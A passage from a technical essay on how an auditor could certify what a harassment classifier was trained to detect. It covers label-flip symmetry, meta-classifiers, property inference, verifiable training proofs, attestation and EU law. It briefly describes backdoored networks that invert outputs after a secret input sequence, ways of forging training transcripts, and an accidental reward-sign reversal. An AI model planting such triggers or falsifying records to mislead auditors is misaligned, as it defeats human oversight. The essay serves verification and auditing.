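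A penalty on large weights restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, but dropout didn't. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller follow-up, also found an early effect when both classes were equally common, and the penalty could strengthen it. With imbalanced data, however, class weights made no visible difference, with or without the penalty. An auditor who finds no shift therefore can't conclude that the developers weighted the classes equally. These experiments measured the classifiers' decisions, so the weighting may still have left traces in the hidden features.

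### Focal loss and the starting bias

Object detectors have an extreme version of the imbalance problem. A detector may check 100,000 locations in a photograph, nearly all of them background. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced a loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well:

FL = −α(1 − q)^γ log q

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 has a hundredth of its usual loss. The loss is also multiplied by an ordinary class weight, which is α for the class coded 1 and 1 − α for the other.

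The γ factor works the same way for P and not-P, since it depends only on how well the network predicts the example. With γ = 2 and equal class weights, comments with a 20% chance of being harassment get a probability of about 0.37, and those with an 80% chance get about 0.63. Both move towards 0.5 by the same amount, so an auditor could recognise the loss from this shift but would see no sign that it favoured either class.

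The α factor could reveal the coding if a team always leaves α at 0.75, whichever class it codes as 1. Errors on the class coded 1 then count three times as much as errors on the other. An auditor who finds that training favoured acceptable text can infer that the team coded acceptable text as 1, but only if she knows about the team's habit, which is a fact about its code.

Lin and colleagues also changed the starting bias so that the network initially gave the rare class a probability of about 0.01. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) gives the formula for a starting probability π:

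b = −log((1 − π) / π)

For π = 0.01, b is about −4.6. This bias initially changes only the readout, but it affects the hidden features from the first update. With a bias of zero, the predicted probability differs from the label by about 0.5 for every comment. With a bias of −4.6, the difference is about 0.99 for harassing comments and 0.01 for acceptable ones, so each harassing comment initially has about 99 times as much influence.

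If Ben codes acceptable text as 1, he starts the bias at +4.6 instead. An auditor who knows the sign of the starting bias and the polarity can tell which class the developers expected to be rare. But training changes the bias to fit the data, so the auditor may not be able to recover its starting value. The 2019 paper at least exempts this bias from weight decay, which would otherwise pull it towards zero.

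### Training on one class only

A one-class method has no labels to reverse. One common design trains a network to place every example near a fixed point c, by minimising the average of

|h(x) − c|²

The score is then the distance from c, so there may be no trained readout. Suppose c is (1, 1) and training puts a typical acceptable comment at (1.2, 0.9), a squared distance of 0.05 from c. An insult, which was not in the training data, might land at (3, −1), a squared distance of 8.

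Here the hidden features can show which class the classifier was trained on. Training on acceptable comments uses different texts from training on harassing ones, and no change to a readout turns one run into the other. The auditor could measure how tightly each class clusters and guess that the tighter one was in the training data. She should also measure this in the original language model, if there was one, because acceptable comments may have already clustered there.

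Even if the auditor correctly guesses which class training concentrated on, that does not show which class the developers wanted to find. A site that trains on acceptable comments usually wants to catch the rest, so the auditor would have to assume that the developers wanted to find the other class. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption needed for class weights. It could also be wrong, since another site might use the same network to pick typical polite comments for its front page.

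### Label words in a pretrained model

Guard models answer in words whose meanings the underlying language model has already learned. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the model's score for "unsafe" exceeds its score for "safe" by 2.0 when it reads an insult. If those are the only two answers, "unsafe" has a probability of 0.88. Anna trains the model to answer "unsafe" to insults, so the probability of her target answer is 0.12 below 1. Ben trains it to answer "safe", so the probability of his is 0.88 below 1. His first gradient is more than seven times as large as Anna's and points in the opposite direction.

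If fine-tuning leaves the readout fixed, Ben's training has to change the hidden features to move insults across the boundary between the two words. An auditor with the original model could run the same insults through both versions and see that the insults had moved. This would show which word training attached to harassment. She could usually learn that more easily by reading the model's answers, but the comparison would help if she suspected that someone had swapped the words in the wrapper.

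Few developers would do what Ben did. More realistically, Ben would keep the ordinary meanings and fine-tune the model to answer "Is this comment acceptable?", while Anna's model answers "Is this comment harassment?" Both would then use associations the model already has. The symmetry argument doesn't establish whether the two models' hidden features would differ, and any difference could be small.

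### Reading training settings from the weights

An auditor could train a classifier on the weights of many other networks and let it find the marks, without specifying in advance which marks to look for. Researchers call such a classifier a meta-classifier. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and saved each one's weights at 20 points during training, producing 320,000 sets of weights.

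One test used networks that all had 92,868 trainable weights. A meta-classifier predicted the training dataset, the optimiser, the activation function, the type of random initialisation and whether the training images had been altered for variety, all with what the paper calls "fairly high accuracy". It did worse on batch size, the number of examples per update. A much simpler method that used only summary statistics for each layer was nearly as accurate for several settings.

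The dataset left stronger traces in the early, convolutional layers than in the later ones, while much of the information about the optimiser was in the biases of the convolutional layers. In another test, slices of 5,000 consecutive weights were enough to predict many settings better than chance. An auditor who examined only the last hidden layer could therefore miss traces elsewhere in the network.

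Eilertsen and colleagues didn't vary the label coding or class weights. Their success in identifying the optimiser is no reason to expect that the label coding can be identified too, because the settings they varied change how the hidden layers learn, while reversing the labels in symmetric training does not.

Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, asked whether a network's weights show what data it learned from, which is closer to the auditor's question. The study used tens of thousands of small networks trained to imitate simple machines. Given 1,000 example networks for each of five machines, the best meta-classifiers identified with 100% accuracy which machine a network had been trained to imitate. With 100 randomly generated machines that resembled one another more closely, the best accuracy was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing.

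Two of the five machines are called SingleDirect and SingleInvert. If SingleInvert reverses SingleDirect's outputs, as the names suggest, they are the published networks most similar to Anna's and Ben's. But the meta-classifiers read all the weights, including the output layers, which can reveal that one network gives the opposite answers, just as Anna's and Ben's readouts do. A relevant test would have hidden the output layers from the meta-classifiers.

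Clemens also trained versions with a backdoor that inverted the outputs for three steps after a secret sequence of inputs. For the SingleDirect machine, one meta-classifier perfectly separated normal networks from those with a backdoor. For SingleInvert, all six methods scored between 48% and 55%, about the same as guessing. Clemens doesn't explain the difference, so a method that works on one machine may not work on a similar one.

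### Recovering the training categories

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) studied larger networks in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*. They fine-tuned 4,000 image classifiers, each on a random 50 of 100 categories, and built ProbeX, which uses the weights of a single hidden layer to predict which categories a network was trained on. Its accuracy was between 70.5% and 88.5%, depending on the pretrained model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is impressive because each category made up only 2% of a network's training data.

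The method needs networks with a common ancestor. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues trained two groups of 500 small networks. The networks in one group all started from the same weights, which came from a single pass of training on other categories. Each network in the other group started from its own random weights. A simple linear meta-classifier predicted the training categories with 84.4% accuracy in the first group and 50.2% in the second. When they doubled the meta-classifier's training set by adding networks from other ancestors, its accuracy on the original family fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. ProbeX has the same limitation and must be retrained for each new family of models.

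For the harassment classifier, ProbeX would not distinguish Anna's training from Ben's. Both sets of training data contain harassing and acceptable comments, so even a perfect list of categories would be the same for both. ProbeX could reveal one-class training, where one category is missing.

The result on common ancestors also matters for meta-classifiers. If Anna and Ben start from the same weights, including the same readout, their hidden features generally differ, and a meta-classifier trained on many such networks might learn to recognise the coding. It would have the same advantage as an auditor who knows the starting readout, and would lose it if each network started with a new random readout.

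### Property inference

Privacy researchers study a related problem called property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a statistic about a model's training data, such as the share of women in a hospital's records. An auditor could use the same methods to estimate how much of a classifier's training data was harassment.

In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) describe distribution inference as a game. A trainer picks one of two data distributions at random and trains a model on a sample from it. The attacker sees the model and guesses which distribution the trainer used. In their main attack, the attacker trains 800 models on each distribution, then trains a meta-classifier on the models' weights. Another attack needs only 50 models per distribution and uses their accuracy on test data. Suri and Evans tested both attacks on 1,000 new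 models per distribution.

An earlier study reported 97% accuracy at telling whether 38% or 65% of the people in a census dataset were women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result under the original conditions. They then repeated the test with no records shared between the attacker and the trainer, datasets of equal size, and a fixed proportion of each label. The accuracy fell to 62%, which means that most of the original success had come from differences other than the share of women. The attack that takes little compute did just as well under these conditions.

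They also convert each attack's accuracy into the number of training records that would be equally informative. Telling a 50% share from a 100% share with 95% accuracy is as informative as about three records, while telling 50% from 52% with the same accuracy is as informative as about 42. By this measure, most attacks on tables and photographs of faces were less informative than two records. Hand X-rays were an exception. A meta-classifier that directly estimated the share of female patients had a mean squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

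Later work extends this to language models. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors and tried to recover the share of female patients. When training covered the whole conversation, they could estimate this share by generating 2,000 texts per prompt and counting the female patients. For Llama 3, the estimates were off by 1.3 percentage points or less on average.

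The share of female patients in the training data was harder to recover when training covered only the doctors' answers, as it does when a guard model learns only to produce labels. With Llama 1, counting the female patients in the model's texts gave an average error of 36.5 points when the true share was 30%, but only 1.5 points when it was 70%. Before fine-tuning, 64.2% of the patients in the model's texts were already female, so the count may have mostly reflected the original model. A second attack, which compared word frequencies with those of 35 to 42 reference models, had errors of about 7 points in one test. The errors rose to about 20 points when the reference models came from a different pretrained model.

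A developer can also hide such traces. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) use further training to shift the share of a model's outputs that have a given property towards a chosen value. They do this without changing the original data, and report that the model remains useful. The same technique could presumably create a misleading trace.

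### The need for reference models

Nearly all of these methods learn to recognize a mark from networks whose training is already known. An auditor with one harassment classifier would have to train dozens or hundreds like it, with the same architecture, a similar dataset and preferably the same pretrained model. If she guesses the training setup wrongly, the meta-classifier may respond to the difference in setup instead of the mark. An auditor who knows the setup in that much detail may well have the label file too, and could check that instead.

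More reference models can't get around the label-flip symmetry. Where training was unequal, they could help to identify the inequality, but not the target.

### A matched-pair experiment

No one seems to have published a study that trained matched networks or guard models on a property and its opposite and compared their hidden features, although a short literature search could easily miss one. The experiment would be fairly simple.

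Both classifiers in a pair would train on the same comments in the same order, with opposite labels. Each comment would keep any class weight when its label was flipped, and training would end after a fixed number of steps. A few pairs would start with mirrored readouts. The hidden features within each of these pairs should match apart from rounding errors. If they don't, something in the training code treats the labels 0 and 1 differently.

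The main test would use independent seeds. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that networks trained from different random starts share a core of features, but that each also learns some rare ones that others don't. A researcher who compared one of Anna's networks with one of Ben's could easily mistake these rare features for an effect of the labels. She would need several hundred networks trained with each coding to train a meta-classifier on their hidden layers alone. She would then test it on networks trained from new seeds, on comments that none of the earlier networks had seen.

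The number of test networks depends on how small an effect she wants to detect. To distinguish 60% accuracy from the 50% expected by chance, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, she needs

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

models. She would need about 111 correct guesses out of 194 to reject chance. Detecting 55% accuracy would take about 783. The test models must come from separate seeds, because two mirrored networks with identical hidden features would count as only one observation about those features.

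If the symmetry argument is right, the meta-classifier should identify the coding of networks trained from scratch with 50% accuracy. Two controls would show whether it works at all. Given the readout as well as the hidden layers, it should identify the coding nearly every time. Given only the hidden layers, it should still beat chance if the researcher gives whichever class is coded 1 ten times the weight in training, at least until the effect of that weight fades.

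The result is harder to predict for guard models. The researcher would fine-tune one group of models to answer "Is this comment harassment?" and another to answer "Is this comment acceptable?", using several phrasings of each question. She would record the hidden features while every model reads the same comments with no question attached, since otherwise the meta-classifier could detect the wording of the prompt. She should also hold out some phrasings and at least one pretrained model for the test. A meta-classifier that reached 80% on familiar models and 50% on the new one would help only an auditor who could build reference models from the same base as the audited model.

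## Certifying what a classifier is for

Traces of unequal training give an auditor a clue about what the developers wanted, but certification requires stronger evidence. Certifying a claim about a classifier means establishing it with evidence that would have come out differently if the claim were false, whatever answer the developer would prefer. A developer's description of a harassment filter, even if accurate, certifies nothing because a dishonest developer could have written the same description.

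The sentence "this classifier is for detecting harassment" contains three claims, about what the network computes, how the developers trained it and what people use it for. The auditor can use a few labelled comments to check what it computes. To certify how it was trained, she needs training records and a way to link them to this network. To certify how it is used, she needs the deployed wrapper and a record of what happened to real comments.

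Proving one claim doesn't prove the others. For example, a site could provide flawless training records for a harassment detector and still use its scores to put the rudest comments at the top of the page.

### One score, two opposite uses

A case from OpenAI shows how small a change can reverse what a model is trained to do. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe using reinforcement learning to train a language model to continue texts in ways that people rated highly. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations with the worst ratings. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and the output stayed fluent. Raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model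 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

The low ratings for explicit text were correct, so an auditor who checked only the ratings would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, she would have had to read the code that turned the ratings into a reward, or look at what the language model was writing. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop the training, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

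In 2022, researchers at a drug discovery company reported that a toxicity predictor they had built to avoid harmful compounds could also be used to find them. The predictor worked equally well for both purposes, so nobody could have told from the predictor alone which one its owners intended.

Further training can also reverse a score, and this does change the weights. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. An auditor could detect that reversal by having the model score a few pairs of answers. But to certify how developers trained a model, she needs records of every later round of training, however short.

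### Label files and starting weights

The most direct evidence of the label coding is the developers' training file, which has a 1 or a 0 beside each comment. If the developers publish the file's hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the file, they can later show that the file has not changed since then. Changing a single label gives a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Computing the hash takes seconds, even for a million comments.

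If the hashes match, the auditor knows that she has the file that existed on that date, but not whether anyone trained this network on it. To show that, she needs what *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data and the weights saved during training. The starting weights are especially useful because a known starting readout breaks the label-flip symmetry, so the hidden features reveal the coding.

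The starting weights also need checking. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who promises to train only on an approved dataset but starts from weights already trained on private data. Every recorded step would still be in order. Similarly, a harassment classifier could start from a network trained to recognise political opinions. The auditor can rule this out if the starting weights match a public model or come from a random seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a way for developers to commit to a seed before training, so that they can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

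The date of the hash matters because the label-flip symmetry lets Ben easily forge his records. He trained with acceptable text as 1 and saved a checkpoint every few steps. He now swaps all the labels in his file and, in every checkpoint, reverses the signs of the readout's weights and bias and of Adam's running averages of their gradients. The averages of the squared gradients stay as they are. The result is a correct transcript of a run with harassment as 1, and an auditor who repeats any step will get the recorded result, apart from rounding errors. The final network has a reversed readout, but one line in the wrapper restores the original classifier's behaviour.

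Ben can't do this if an independent party received the hashes of his label file and starting weights before training began. He could still deposit hashes for both versions and later reveal whichever suits him, so the auditor should ask for every hash he deposited.

### Re-running parts of the training

Repeating the whole training run costs as much as the original. Several recent systems therefore repeat only random parts of it. In Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, the person who trains the network records the weights at the start and end of every 50 steps. After each pass through the data, they combine the hashes of these checkpoints into a single hash and publish it. A verifier then picks ten segments at random, re-runs them on the declared data and computes for each

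error = |re-run end − claimed end| / |re-run end − start|

where the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If the segment moved the weights by 2.0 and the two ends differ by 0.02, the error is 0.01. An honest error is rarely zero, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore measures the error on segments of her own training run and sets a tolerance above it.

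Nguyen and colleagues tested this on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. When they secretly flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of a classifier's training labels, the system rejected every run. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one of the three kinds of network, and none for the other two.

Partly invented runs were harder to catch. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier checks k segments, the chance that all the checked segments are genuine is at most (1 − s)^k. When a tenth of the run is fake and the verifier checks ten segments, this bound is 35%, and in the tests 31% to 47% of such runs passed. Checking 29 segments would lower the bound to below 5%. The re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mainly because the verifier trains a reference network.

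Larger models need a method that takes less computation. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) have the customer publish the starting weights, data and procedure before an outside company does the training. A committee then re-runs random intervals of the training and compares gradients, with a tolerance measured on different types of processor. This added 14.3% to the computation when they fine-tuned a Qwen3 language model. The system detected every dropped batch, outdated update, undeclared loss of precision and change to the data that they tried. It relies on most of the committee being honest and doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's stored averages.

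In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-run about 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory by at most 11%. A verifier can check whether the training data included a particular text. A guard model's training text includes the label word, so an auditor should be able to check whether the data contained an insult followed by "unsafe". But she needs the starting weights, and the fast version of the method assumes that developers can't tamper with a disguised program that signs the records.

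Random checks are poorly suited to finding a reversed readout because the reversal takes a single operation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. The records would be wrong only at the joins, which random samples would probably miss. Reversing the readout between the last checkpoint and the released network creates one such join. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't yet require the last checkpoint to match the submitted model, although comparing the two hashes would be enough to check this. An auditor should always compare them herself.

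### Cryptographic proofs of training

Re-running requires the verifier to see at least some of the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The developer first commits to the data and weights by publishing short fingerprints that make later changes detectable. The developer then writes the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime and must show that every equation holds.

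Matrix multiplication produces sums with a huge number of terms, and a method called sumcheck makes them quick to check. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number the developer couldn't have predicted, so a false claim is overwhelmingly likely to fail.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof of training, which can show that the released weights were produced by starting from public weights and applying a declared program, including the loss and optimiser, to a committed dataset. If the dataset includes the labels and a key to their meaning, the proof also shows how the developers coded the labels. The commitment must still be made before training, because otherwise Ben could produce a valid proof from his forged transcript.

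*VeriLoRA* (2025) proves every part of a fine-tuning step, for a method that trains a small addition to a language model and leaves the rest fixed. Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore take between 34 and 69 hours to prove. Proving the training of an activation monitor with a few thousand weights should be much faster, provided the verifier accepts the host's hidden features as given.

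A developer can also prove facts about the finished model or its data separately. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses any texts, then proves the model's scores on those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and verification took less than half a second. The auditor could find the polarity of a secret classifier this way, but would learn nothing about its training.

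*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and weights and later answers auditors' queries with proofs. An auditor could ask what share of the comments containing "pathetic" are labeled 1, without seeing the comments.

None of these proofs shows that the labels were right. Whether a comment is harassment depends on human judgement, which lies outside the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all computations that rely on an outside source of answers, in a standard theoretical model. They can cover them all if the source cryptographically signs each answer. On the news site, raters could sign their judgement of each comment, such as "harassment". The developers could still choose whether to write "harassment" as 1 or 0, but they couldn't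 change the raters' judgement.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the label file | the file hasn't changed since a certain date | any | seconds |
| Re-run segments, Nguyen and colleagues | sampled steps follow from the declared data | up to 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times retraining |
| Re-run intervals, Su and colleagues | sampled steps match within a tolerance | language, vision and image-generation models | 14.3% more computation |
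| Fingerprints and re-runs, Liu and Sharma | which data the training used | up to 2 billion weights | up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proof, *VeriLoRA* | every step of a fine-tuning run | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof, Liang and colleagues | scores on the auditor's texts, and nothing about training | up to 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations at the largest size |

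### When the wrapper reverses the score

None of the evidence in this table would reveal a negation added later in the wrapper. Suppose the developers prove that they coded harassment as 1 and that "You are pathetic, stop writing here" scores 0.88. The next day, a programmer adds a line that subtracts the score from 1, so the blocking rule receives 0.12. The hash of the label file still matches, the re-run segments still reproduce the checkpoints, and the zero-knowledge proofs are still valid, but the site now publishes the insult and blocks polite comments.

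The developers could include the wrapper in a proof, since proving one subtraction takes almost no computation. But the proof would cover only the wrapper they submitted, so the auditor would still need evidence that the site is running it.

Some processors can supply part of that evidence through attestation. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). If that software includes the network, the wrapper and the threshold, adding a minus sign changes the measurement. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the check took about 1.2 seconds, roughly 1% longer than the hardware's own attestation.

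The auditor must trust the manufacturer, and Su and colleagues cite recent work on attacks that remain possible on such hardware. The measurement also misses settings that the program reads after launch, such as a threshold in a separate file. It can't cover how people use the result either. For example, moderators could start reviewing the comments with the lowest scores instead of the highest without changing the software.

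### Intended purpose in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can determine a classifier's intended purpose from the provider's documents and statements, without examining any weights. The Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. That use is determined from the information the provider supplies in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation.

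The provider of a system that the Act classifies as high-risk must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep the documentation for ten years afterwards. It must cover the system's intended purpose, what the system is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from and, where relevant, how people labelled them. An auditor needs roughly this information to determine whether a classifier was trained to detect a property or its opposite.

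These duties are not yet in force. They would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Separate documentation duties for general-purpose models, which could include the language model behind a guard model, began on 2 August 2025.

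Moderating reader comments is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the news site's filter would probably need none of the high-risk documentation. If a recruitment company used the same filter to rank job applicants by the tone of their letters, it would change the intended purpose to a high-risk one and would therefore have the duties of a provider under the Act, even though the filter's weights were unchanged.

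The legal definition establishes which use the provider must answer for, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider's documents are true. Because the definition covers sales materials as well as manuals, an auditor should compare them. If a brochure offers "civility ranking" and the manual describes blocking harassment, that would be evidence of two purposes or of a careless provider.

### Evidence against a stated purpose

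Internal features are still worth examining for certification, because they can expose a false account of what a classifier does. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a filter responds only to harassment, but to confirm it, an auditor would have to rule out every other property the filter might respond to.

Suppose the developers say that their filter detects harassment, but the auditor finds a hidden feature that responds to criticism of a new tax. She writes 100 pairs of polite comments that differ only in whether they support or oppose the tax. In 40 pairs, the filter blocks exactly one comment, and in 38 of those it blocks the one that opposes the tax. If opinion made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of its blocking the opposing comment in 38 or more of the 40 would be less than one in a billion. When she replaces the feature's value with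 its average, the filter blocks only three of those 38 comments. The developers' description of the filter is therefore false, even if their records support it.

She could have run the pairs without looking inside the network, but she might never have thought to test opinions about a tax. Internal features are most useful here as a source of suspicions to test on the output. Finding the feature is not enough, since the filter may not use it.

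The result also doesn't show that anyone set out to suppress an opinion. Perhaps most of the abusive comments in the training data came from opponents of the tax, and the network learned the wrong property. To find out whether the cause was a flawed dataset or a deliberate choice, she would need the label file, the instructions to the raters and probably the developers' correspondence.

The auditor can also refute some accounts of training. If the developers say that they weighted both classes equally, but harassment is much rarer among high-scoring comments than the scores imply, they need to explain the discrepancy. If they provide a seed, a label file and reproducible training code, and the auditor gets different hidden features when she runs the code, at least one of the three is wrong.

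However, this kind of evidence can't settle whether a filter was trained to detect harassment or acceptable text. A filter that blocks opponents of a tax detects both equally poorly, so the tax feature counts equally against both descriptions. Inspecting the weights can also miss deliberately planted behaviour, so finding nothing suspicious doesn't certify the developers' account.

### A checklist for the auditor

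1. Write down the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. Name the property, the version of the network, the place where you read the score and the action that follows.
2. Collect everything the provider has published about the purpose, including sales materials, and note any contradictions.
3. Record hashes of the network, the wrapper, the threshold and any prompt or policy. Check that the live system uses the same ones, by attestation if the hardware allows it.
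4. Find the polarity with matched pairs, both at the network's output and after the wrapper, and follow each comment through to the site's action.
5. Look for features that don't fit the stated purpose. Test each one by changing it and by writing new pairs, and report any that affect the decision.
6. Obtain the label file and the key to its codes. Ask an independent party when the developers deposited the hash, and whether they deposited others.
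7. Trace the starting weights to a public model or to a seed that the developers committed to in advance.
8. Re-run random segments of the training. If the data are secret, ask for a zero-knowledge proof and read exactly which statement it proves.
9. Compare the last checkpoint with the released network yourself, and ask for records of any later training.
10. Take a sample of real comments from the site's logs and check what happened to them. Ask the moderators how they use the scores.
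11. Report separately on what the network computes, how the developers trained it and what people use it for. If there are no reliable training records, write that the label coding is unknown.
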